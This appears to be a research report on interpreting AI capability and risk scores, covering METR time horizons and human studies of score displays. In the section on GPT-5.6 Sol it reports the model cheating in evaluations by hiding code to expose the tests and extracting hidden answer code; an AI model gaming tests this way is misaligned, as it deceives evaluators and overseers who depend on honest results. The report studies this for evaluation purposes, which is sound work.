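$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

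Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

This works well when the model passes many tasks and fails many others. For a very capable model, the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent may be longer than almost all of the tasks, and METR then has to extend the curve to estimate it. The table shows three invented models that each complete 80 per cent of 8-hour tasks.

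| Slope | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 80% | 21 hours |
| 0.6 | 96% | 80% | 40 hours |
| 0.4 | 93% | 80% | 88 hours |

The longest horizon is four times the shortest, but within the tested range the models differ by only a few points on short tasks. A few broken one-hour tasks could therefore double a model's horizon. Failing more of the short tasks also lengthens the horizon, because it flattens the curve.

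More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It had not added any newer models by early September.

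Even below 16 hours, the horizon depends on how accurately METR knows the length of each task. If a task listed at 16 hours takes a skilled person only six hours, a model that completes it gets too much credit. Errors like this flatten the curve, which lengthens the horizons of models near the edge of the suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for them could cut the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though the cut could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A 12-hour horizon would fall to about 8 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 12.

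### One model with three time horizons

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR also found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

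| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate then depends on extending the curve, as in the invented example.

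Cheating also weakens METR's usual assumption that a pass is evidence that a model can do the work. A model that found the answer by cheating might or might not have been able to do the work honestly. If METR caught all the cheating, counting every case as a failure gives an approximate minimum for the model's honest ability, and counting every case as a success gives a maximum. A buyer who needs work done within the rules has good reason to use the lower figure. A safety board that wants to know what the model could do if it tried can't get a precise answer from either figure.

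METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

Publishing all three estimates was much more informative than publishing only the standard one. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly the same as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only that figure would probably have thought the two models were about equally capable, and wouldn't have learned that the result depended on a decision about cheating.

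### What a time horizon does not measure

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, but because it is given in hours, it is easy to misread as the model's running time. The website Aigazine reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of about 6.5 hours and took this to mean that the model could finish half of the test tasks in that time. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a 6.5-hour horizon should also complete well over half of the tasks in the suite, because nearly nine in ten of them take people less than eight hours.

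Aigazine is a minor website, but more careful readers can also define the horizon loosely. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* correctly explains the fitted curve, but the same page describes the horizon as the length of the longest task a model can complete. In fact, models fail some tasks shorter than their horizon and complete some longer ones. By contrast, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) states that the horizon doesn't measure continuous running time.

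A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its horizon, though readers may also assume it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer could therefore find the model reliable or useless for work of this length, depending on which tasks the work resembles, and the horizon doesn't show which.

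The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the number also covers a limited range of subjects. In guidance from January, METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models are poor at reading screens. A 10-hour horizon for software would be 6 to 15 minutes for visual computer use. The guidance puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

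For some collections of tasks, the method may not work at all. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a task on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly track how many hours a job takes an engineer, so the usual relation between length and difficulty seems to be missing there. METR does not explain this in its guidance. It also advises readers not to care whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

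*How to game the METR plot* also objects that METR's data contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A reply to the essay accepts that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argues that six years of data and similar trends in other datasets also support the conclusion of exponential progress. Both points seem right. The measurements are much better evidence of a trend across many models than of a difference between two models.

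### Workers who received the wrong scores

Notices like METR's help only after somebody has found the problem. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what people did when nobody had told them that a score was wrong. It analyses decisions by child-protection hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about which calls to investigate.

In August 2016, the county gave the workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case. One statistical model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. The score was the highest result from either model for any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

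A technical fault sometimes caused database queries to return zero when the true value was not zero, for example for a family's earlier contact with child services. This made some scores wrong, though most were correct or close. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and the recalculated ones. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the score's introduction.

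The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on their screens. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of cases whose correct score was higher, but about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15 per cent in the second. These offers didn't depend on the recalculated score, so they are good evidence that the workers had picked out families who needed help.

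Workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only among the highest displayed scores. Workers overrode the mandatory label more often when it was a mistake, but they still investigated 57 per cent of those cases, compared with 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory.

This doesn't show that the workers noticed the fault. A worker who reads about a family's long history of neglect and decides to investigate will make the right decision without asking why the score is low. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the values behind the score, which implies that they didn't. The workers protected individual families from the errors, but the tool kept producing wrong scores.

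The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the original records, including the correct values where the score had used wrong ones. They also knew how to use those records because they had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both conditions probably mattered, but they couldn't test them separately because they were studying past decisions rather than running an experiment. People hired after the score was introduced might do worse.

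It is also unclear whether showing the inputs would have helped. A worker who saw "previous reports: 0" for a family with a thick file would have had a good chance of spotting the fault, but another might have trusted the summary and never opened the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible, and an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues using unusual apartments gives some support to the second.

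### Unfamiliar cases in experiments

An experiment can control which cases a model gets wrong. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained simple models on part of their data and tested them on the rest. For two tasks about defendants, the models learned from people aged at least 25 or 26 and then predicted the behaviour of younger ones. For a third, recognising someone's profession from a short biography, the model learned from longer texts and then classified shorter ones. For each task, 1,296 online participants judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases.

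| Task | AI alone, familiar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant break the terms of release? | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Will the defendant reoffend within two years? | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Which of five professions is it? | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

On the tasks about defendants, where guessing would be right half the time, the models' accuracy fell by 9 to 13 points on younger defendants, to about the level of people working alone. Liu and colleagues chose the age limits to make this drop as large as possible, so a typical change of population may reduce accuracy less.

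People assisted by the AI did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and it nearly disappeared in the tasks about defendants, but people did not do significantly better than the AI in any condition. Most of the narrowing could be due to the AI doing worse on unfamiliar cases.

More encouragingly, in the task about the terms of release, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising the AI's errors on unfamiliar cases. But the same difference appeared among participants who never saw a prediction. They can't have recognised the AI's errors, and their "agreement" only means that they happened to give the same answer as the AI. The result shows that people and the AI made different mistakes about young defendants, but it is weak evidence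 that anyone noticed the AI's mistakes.

Participants who saw predictions also agreed less with the correct ones for young defendants, so they were departing from the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. In the task about professions, participants in every group that saw the AI's advice agreed with wrong predictions about as often for short biographies as for long ones.

Some participants saw the weight of each fact in the prediction and could change a defendant's details to see how the prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, more of them found this display useful than participants with a simpler one. It didn't make them more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the task about the terms of release, the people who had it throughout accepted wrong predictions most often, though the difference from the simpler display wasn't significant.

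This is less surprising given what the display contained. Participants could learn from the weights that the model treats youth as a sign of risk, and by how much, but the prediction for a 19-year-old was presented in the same way as the prediction for a 40-year-old. They would have needed the age range of the training data to discover that it included no one under 25.

In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied the same kind of change, called covariate shift, in which a model's inputs differ from the data it was trained on. Participants relied on the model more for unfamiliar data, where it was less accurate. Making them aware that the model might do worse on such data reduced this overreliance, but visualisations of the data and the model's performance didn't seem to help. People may rely on a model most when a case is unfamiliar to them, without considering that it may also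 be unlike the model's training data.

### Information that exposes a wrong score

According to Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, people who get little feedback about a model's accuracy judge it by how often it agrees with them on questions where they feel confident. This can catch a score that gives absurd results for familiar cases, but it won't catch a mistake that the reviewer shares. It also doesn't help when the model being scored is so capable or unusual that the reviewer isn't confident about anything.

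A direct warning requires less interpretation. Software can compare a new case with the data a model learned from and report how unfamiliar the case is. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested this idea with health predictions. In an online study, participants put less trust in predictions with a low confidence score and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. These results concern trust and willingness, so they don't establish that participants made better decisions. Still, participants responded to the warning, which the weights in the experiment by Liu and colleagues did not provide.

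METR's 16-hour notice is a warning of this kind, and readers can use it without knowing the tasks. A sensible reader would take a 40-hour horizon to mean "probably long, but beyond what these tests can measure", and would not compare it with another model's 30-hour horizon.

A notice about range would not have exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because 11.3 hours is well below the limit. Finding it required looking at what the model had done. METR uses language models and keywords to search its test runs for signs of cheating, and several people then check the suspicious runs. These runs are the closest thing AI evaluators have to Allegheny County's original records. A safety board that receives only the final score can't repeat the check, but it can ask whether anyone read the runs, how many successes turned out to be cheating, and what the score would be if the evaluators had treated those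 cases differently.

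## Telling reviewers which inputs a score uses

The simplest way to show a score's components is to list its inputs, without their weights, contributions or values. The list is mainly meant to keep reviewers from double counting, by letting them see which facts the score already includes and adjust it only for others.

### What a list is worth

Suppose a reviewer has read a report by outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave. She should add 10 points of risk if the score leaves the report out, and nothing if the score already includes it. She thinks the two cases are equally likely.

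Without a list of inputs, a reviewer who adds 10 is right half the time and 10 points too high the rest of the time. Adding nothing is just as bad, except that her errors are 10 points too low. Her best compromise is to add 5, which is always wrong by 5. With a list, she knows whether to add 10 or nothing, so she is right every time.

More generally, let $d$ be the right adjustment for a fact that the score omits, and $q$ the probability she gives to its being included. The best she can do without a list is to add $(1-q)d$, which leaves a typical error of

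$$d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The benefit of listing a score's inputs is 5 points when a reviewer has no idea whether the score includes a particular report, but only about 2 points when she is already 95 per cent sure that it does. A list therefore adds little for well-known benchmark results, which most readers would expect a capability score to use. It helps much more with outside reports, incident records and private tests.

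### The forecasting experiments

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that people tend to average their own forecast with an algorithm's in a fixed proportion. In the second experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, they then tested feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses. This reduced people's prediction error by 25 per cent. It helped them work out how to depart from the algorithm, even when they couldn't see how it used those inputs.

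That is a large improvement to get from a display that contains no information about how well any product will sell. Besides reminding people to pay attention, the list shows which inputs the algorithm used. Even an ideal forecaster needs to know that to work out how much of her own evidence is new.

In the third experiment, an intervention encouraged people to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, instead of weighting it against their own estimate. Prediction error fell by 34 per cent. The buyer in the earlier coat example would start from the algorithm's 100, add 20 for the television appearance and ignore her own estimate of 70.

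The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the nine-point difference between them doesn't measure what the intervention adds to a list. In the first experiment, averaging in a fixed proportion increased error by 20 to 61 per cent, and eliminating an increase of that size would reduce error by 17 to 38 per cent. Both reductions fall within that range. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that simple instructions can remove much of the added error.

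The third experiment resembles the proposal in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* to ask people for an adjustment instead of a forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong show that the benefit depends on random error, where a person gives different answers to the same facts on different days. If the buyer's estimate from the public inputs were always 30 coats too low, the firm could learn this from her past forecasts and add 30. When a forecaster is perfectly consistent, asking for a forecast works as well as asking for an adjustment.

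The table gives an invented example in which private information typically changes sales by 20 coats. The firm knows how unreliable the buyer is and discounts her answers accordingly, using the earlier formula for partial adjustments.

| Her random error on public inputs | Her random error on private information | Final error if the firm asks for a forecast | Final error if it asks for an adjustment |
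|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 20 | 15.6 | 14.1 |

Asking for an adjustment helps a lot in the second row, where she misreads the public inputs but judges her private information well. It helps much less in the third, because the adjustment is unreliable. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted both effects and found support for them in controlled experiments with students and paid online workers.

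AI reviewers are probably closer to the third row, because they can rarely tell how many points something like a leaked test added to a score. Asking them for an adjustment wouldn't improve their estimate of the effect.

### Facts that a list cannot sort

A score can partly reflect a fact that isn't on its list of inputs. Suppose the coat algorithm uses the month but not the weather, and the buyer hears that January will be snowy. Sales are 40 coats above the yearly average in a snowy January and 30 above it in an ordinary one. The forecast already includes the 30, based on past years' sales, so she should add 10. If she sees that weather isn't on the list and adds 40, she counts 30 coats twice.

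The same can happen with a risk score. A reviewer might discover that a developer spent very little on safety training. A score is unlikely to include that budget, but poor training should have lowered the model's results on refusal tests. If the score uses those tests, she should adjust the score only for dangers the tests would miss.

Overlap is even harder to judge when the person and the algorithm examine the same thing. In the radiology experiment described earlier, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information the AI lacked did (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The radiologists had useful evidence of their own but didn't allow for its overlap with the AI's.

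A list of inputs could partly help. If the AI didn't use the patient's medical history, a radiologist could safely treat the history as new information. But if the entry were "X-ray image", she would learn only that the AI had used the same image she had. She still wouldn't know whether it had failed to detect the faint shadow that worried her or had based its prediction mainly on that shadow.

Other facts are new to the score but don't help predict the outcome. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. From a list of inputs, such a judge could learn that the algorithm already counts previous arrests, but not whether a defendant's manner in court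 predicts anything.

These results look less favourable to human judgement than those of the Dane County trial, where one judge's overrides seemed to improve on the recommendations. That judge may have been better than most, or just more lenient. Either way, a list of inputs will probably help most when reviewers have good information and are unsure whether the score includes it.

### When a longer list makes a score more persuasive

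Listing a score's inputs may also make people use the score more, whether or not it is right. In an experiment that examined this, Americans eligible for jury service decided on civil commitment, which means confining a person who may be dangerous but has not been convicted of a crime. The researchers gave them a statistical estimate of the person's risk of violence and varied the number of underlying risk factors listed, for example three or six.

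The number of factors affected how likely participants were to use the estimate in their decision. More detail also made the estimate seem more relevant to the person in front of them. The extra factors made a difference only to participants who rated themselves as less good with numbers.

One plausible explanation is that such an estimate describes a group, and a juror may doubt that it has much to do with one particular person. A figure of 26 per cent means that about 26 in every 100 people with these characteristics became violent. Listing six characteristics instead of three may make the estimate seem more like a description of an individual, because fewer people share all six.

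The experiment measured whether people used the estimate, not whether using it led to better decisions. Naming more of the factors behind an estimate doesn't make it more accurate. Suppose a longer list of factors leads 20 more jurors in every 100 to follow the estimate. Those jurors will probably decide better if the estimate is right, but they will overestimate the risk if it comes from a population with a much higher rate of violence, as in the base-rate examples earlier.

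A long list of benchmarks could have this effect on readers of an AI risk score. The Systemic Risk Index draws on 19 public benchmarks, which sounds thorough, but its rating for loss of control comes from only one of them. Readers would easily see this in a list grouped by risk, but not in a single list of 19 names.

Members of safety boards are presumably better with numbers than the average juror, so the length of a list of inputs may influence them less. But executives, politicians and journalists read these scores too. Anyone testing a list on these readers should include some wrong scores. If the list makes people more likely to follow wrong scores as well as right ones, it is making the scores more persuasive without helping people judge them.

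### Showing only the top factors

When a score has dozens of inputs, its designers may prefer to show only the few that matter most in each case. Readers then have to guess what the display left out. Guo and Spiess (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm has all the facts about a case but can show a person only a limited number. The person estimates the rest and makes a decision. The algorithm's designer and the person want the same outcome.

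Guo and Spiess compare two ways of filling the gaps. A naive reader takes the facts at face value and ignores why the algorithm chose them. A sophisticated reader knows the rule for choosing and also learns from what is missing. If $X$ stands for all the facts, $I$ for the set that the algorithm shows and $\sigma$ for its rule, their beliefs are

$$\text{naive: } P(X \mid X_I) \qquad\qquad \text{sophisticated: } P(X \mid X_I,\ \sigma(X)=I)$$

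Suppose a risk score is the plain average of ten test results. The results are independent, and each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A dashboard shows only the three highest results, which for one model are 90, 80 and 75.

A naive reader assumes that the seven hidden tests average 50, as tests usually do, and estimates the composite at about 60. A sophisticated reader realises that the dashboard would have shown any score above 75, so the hidden scores should average about 37.5, which puts the composite at about 51. A naive reader would overestimate less alarming models too, putting the average model on this dashboard at about 60 when the true average is 50.

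Printing the composite beside the top factors largely fixes this. If the composite is 51, the ten tests add up to 510. Subtracting the 245 points shown for the top three leaves 265 for the other seven, or about 38 each. A reader could easily do this arithmetic, but one who didn't think of it might still imagine that the other seven are serious risks too.

The choice of factors can mislead readers even when every number is correct. If a developer showed its three *lowest* risks instead, a naive reader would put the average model at about 40. Guo and Spiess assume the designer wants to help, but they note that a designer with other aims could deceive people by leaving out the most relevant facts.

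They also work out which facts a well-meaning designer should show to a naive reader. When the facts are independent and each is either true or false, the designer should show the ones that would surprise the reader most. A fact's surprise is $(x-p)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false, and $p$ is how often it is true in general.

Suppose a display has room for one fact about each AI model. Half of all models have freely downloadable weights, and 2 per cent have tampered with their own tests. If the display must show the same fact for every model, it should show whether the weights are downloadable, since readers are more uncertain about that. But when a model has tampered with its tests, readers will still assume only a 2 per cent chance that it did. A display that adapts to each model would mention tampering when it happened and the weights otherwise. Adapting the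 display reduces the average squared error from 0.0196 to 0.0054.

Similarly, if a display of the ten tests showed only the results furthest from 50, in either direction, the hidden results would average about 50 and a naive reader's guess would be about right. But an unusually safe result of 2 would be shown before a risk of 90, because it is further from 50. A safety board would probably rather see the 90, with the composite printed next to it.

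Guo and Spiess show that designers can go badly wrong if they try to exploit the fact that sophisticated readers learn from the choice of what to display. In one of their examples, the first quantity is 0 or 1 and the second is 0 or an odd number such as 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The display shows the first quantity if the sum is odd and the second if it is even. A reader who knows this rule can always work out both. For instance, if the display shows that the first quantity is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second is 0.

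A naive reader who sees that 1 guesses 4.5 for the large quantity. This reader's squared error averages 10.25 over all four combinations, but would average 0.25 if the display always showed the large quantity. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers because real people may be a mixture of both types. They also prove that finding the best display for sophisticated readers is computationally intractable in general, even if the display shows only one fact.

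They illustrate the simpler approach with data on about 1,500 homes in Minneapolis–St Paul. When the display could show up to ten characteristics, choosing them separately for each home reduced the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same ones for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than the price. A true fact can mislead a reader. For example, large houses are usually expensive, so mentioning a house's size makes the guess worse if that house is unusually cheap for some unrecorded reason.

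No people took part in this exercise, and the simulated reader had accurate information about how the characteristics usually go together. The algorithm also chose facts by calculating how close each would bring the reader to the right answer, so it needed that answer in advance. A program that picks facts about an AI model could be given all the model's test results, but not the right answer about what harm the model will cause. It could help a board estimate the results it isn't shown, but it couldn't safely withhold a fact because that fact would make the board too worried.

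Top factors are also a poor substitute for a full list of inputs. Suppose a score uses 40 tests and the display names three. A reviewer who has read that the model failed one of the other 37 may notice that the test isn't displayed, assume the score left it out, and count the failure a second time. A full list is supposed to prevent this error. Designers who want to highlight a few results should make the full list available beside them and explain how they chose the highlights.

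### From sales forecasts to safety reviews

Suppose a safety board is considering a model for use in a bank. The composite score averages the results of several refusal tests, a hacking test and a manipulation test. The list of inputs also gives the model version and the tools it had. A reviewer has four worries about the model.

| What the reviewer knows | What she finds on the list | What she should do |
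|---|---|---|
| The model did badly on a published hacking test | The same test, with the same results | Leave the score alone |
| The bank will let it use payment software | Tests without any such tools | Adjust for the tools, or ask for a new test |
| The developer has retrained it since the tests | The earlier version | Ask for the tests again |
| The developer's chief scientist has resigned | Nothing about staff | Find out whether it matters before adjusting |

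A list that read only "refusals, cyber, manipulation" would not have settled the first three. The list also has to include only what enters the score, not everything on the dashboard. A reviewer who assumed that the Systemic Risk Index's CBRN grade included the WMDP results displayed with it would ignore those results because she thought they were already counted, when she should have considered them separately.

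As with the leaked test, the reviewer can't work out from any list how many points to add for the bank's software. In the first row, the reviewer only has to leave the score alone, which requires no such estimate. A list will therefore probably help AI reviewers most dependably by preventing mistaken adjustments. It should help less when an adjustment is needed, at least until they can learn from the results of earlier ones.

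Researchers could test whether knowing a composite score's inputs helps reviewers, and they wouldn't have to wait for a model to cause harm. They could give reviewers the score and a file of facts about a real model, including some already in the score, and ask them to predict the model's result on another test, which the researchers know but withhold. Half the reviewers would also get a list of the score's inputs. The researchers could then measure whether the list made predictions more accurate and whether it stopped reviewers from adjusting for facts already in the score.

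## Showing the weights and contributions behind a score

A list of inputs shows reviewers what a score already counts, but not how much each input matters. A display can add the weights, which are the same for every case, or the contributions, which differ from case to case. Reviewers can use the contributions to follow the calculation from the measurements to the total.

### Adding up to a total

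Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a simple formula to predict the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. It starts at minus $260,000 and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One apartment, which they invented, has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
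|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 3 | $350,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Floor area (square feet) | 726 | $1,000 | $726,000 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −$260,000 |
| Predicted price | | | $1,516,000 |

Someone who sees only the total might imagine a large apartment. The contributions show that bathrooms add more to the price than floor area does, which should seem suspicious, because few buyers would pay $700,000 extra for a second and third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. The bathroom weight presumably works for ordinary apartments because extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms.

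A weight therefore doesn't measure what would happen if only that input changed. A second version of the formula has eight inputs, including the total number of rooms. That input has a negative weight to correct for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, but a reader could easily conclude that extra rooms make an apartment cheaper, or that the formula is broken.

Contributions also depend on what the score is compared with. Model B, from the first example in this report, has a composite risk of 60, made up of 30 for cyber, 20 for biology and 10 for autonomy. Compared with model A, which gets 20 for each, B's contributions are +10, 0 and −10. Both versions are correct, but autonomy appears to add to B's risk in the first and reduce it in the second, so a display needs to state which comparison it uses.

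Components have exact contributions like these only when the scoring rule adds them together. In a geometric mean, the effect of one component depends on the others. Raising a safety value from 10 to 20 increases the geometric mean by about 8 points if the other value is 40, but by about 12 if the other value is 90. Methods such as SHAP can still divide the total among the inputs, but few readers could check the result by hand.

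### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. One group had no model. The other four had the two-input or the eight-input formula, with its weights either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two formulas gave identical rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups could come only from the presentation.

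After practising on ten apartments, participants judged twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price. The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, although the two-input formula predicted $1.19 million. The other was the invented apartment with three bathrooms.

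The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the participants. The table gives approximate effect sizes in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. An effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome and comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction: two visible weights against the other three displays | 0.9 better | 1.0 better |
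| Following the model on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden ones | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant |
| Departing from the wrong price of the invented apartment: visible against hidden weights | 0.2 worse | 0.3 worse |

Seeing two weights made people much better at predicting the model's output, but worse at correcting its mistake. It did not make them more likely to follow the model when they should have. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights were about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated price for an invented apartment than people who didn't. In the second experiment, the difference was nearly $7,000, equivalent to almost $70,000 at New York prices.

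The results for the real apartment with two bathrooms are harder to interpret than those for the invented apartment. People who saw the weights made larger errors, but their estimates didn't stay significantly closer to the model's price. These findings are hard to reconcile because the model's price was inflated, so an estimate further from the true price should normally be closer to the model's.

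Showing participants eight weights led to worse results than showing them two. Of the four groups, the participants who saw eight were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated most from those predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in both experiments.

Participants made larger errors when they departed from the model's predictions, because the model was more accurate than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports average errors of about $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone. Most people would have made smaller errors on ordinary apartments by copying the model's prediction.

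### Why visible weights hid the mistake

The weights contained the clue participants needed to spot the formula's flaw. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the unusual apartments after noticing how much the formula added for each bathroom. But they were looking for a flaw, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another. The researchers suspect information overload. With so many numbers on the screen, participants may not have noticed that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

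They also suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. People who could see the model's two weights could work out that it would predict about $1.5 million, and their guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price. People who couldn't see the weights tended to guess too low a prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, but this gave them a better starting point for estimating the price.

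In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They later saw each estimate again, next to the model's prediction, and could revise it. Visible weights no longer made a significant difference to how well people corrected the mistakes, and the effect was below 0.1 for both unusual apartments. Participants had now examined each apartment without weights to distract them, and the screen showed them their own earlier estimate. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

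The fourth experiment, with 800 people and the two-input formula, came closer to doing so. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so that guess couldn't anchor them. But people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the price of two invented apartments, by 0.35 to 0.37 standard deviations, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

Half of the participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, the disadvantage of visible weights fell to zero for one apartment and to 0.16 for the other, and neither result was significant. For the second apartment, the experiment can't show whether the disadvantage disappeared or only shrank.

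Overload is a plausible explanation, but nobody measured what participants noticed. If the quantity of numbers were the main problem, eight weights should have made the mistake harder to spot than two did, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no strong effect of this kind. Perhaps even two weights are distracting, or people find a calculation more convincing when they can follow it. The red message could counteract either effect.

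Asking reviewers for their own estimates before they see the score seems sensible, but it has to happen before they learn the weights. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price just before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had started to use the formula themselves. Members of a safety board who see the same weights every month might do this too, and their estimates would then no longer be independent of the score.

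### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors use more knowledge than people guessing apartment prices, so they might be better at recognizing a bad explanation. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, with 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician chose a drug for each of 17 hypothetical patients and, for 12 of them, saw a recommendation supposedly made by an algorithm. The researchers deliberately made a third of these recommendations wrong. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the chosen drugs.

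| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with a statement that it used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |
| Wrong recommendation, with four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to it | 0.262 |

Of the explanations tested, the four contributing facts are the closest to a display of contributions. Clinicians who saw them did worst, and were the only group to do significantly worse than clinicians with no recommendation. However, the differences among the explanations were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the four facts made a wrong recommendation more harmful. There is also no evidence that they helped clinicians reject one.

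The explanations didn't help with correct recommendations either. Accuracy was 0.394 without an explanation and 0.397 with the four facts. Clinicians also felt about equally confident whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, so their confidence wouldn't have revealed the problem.

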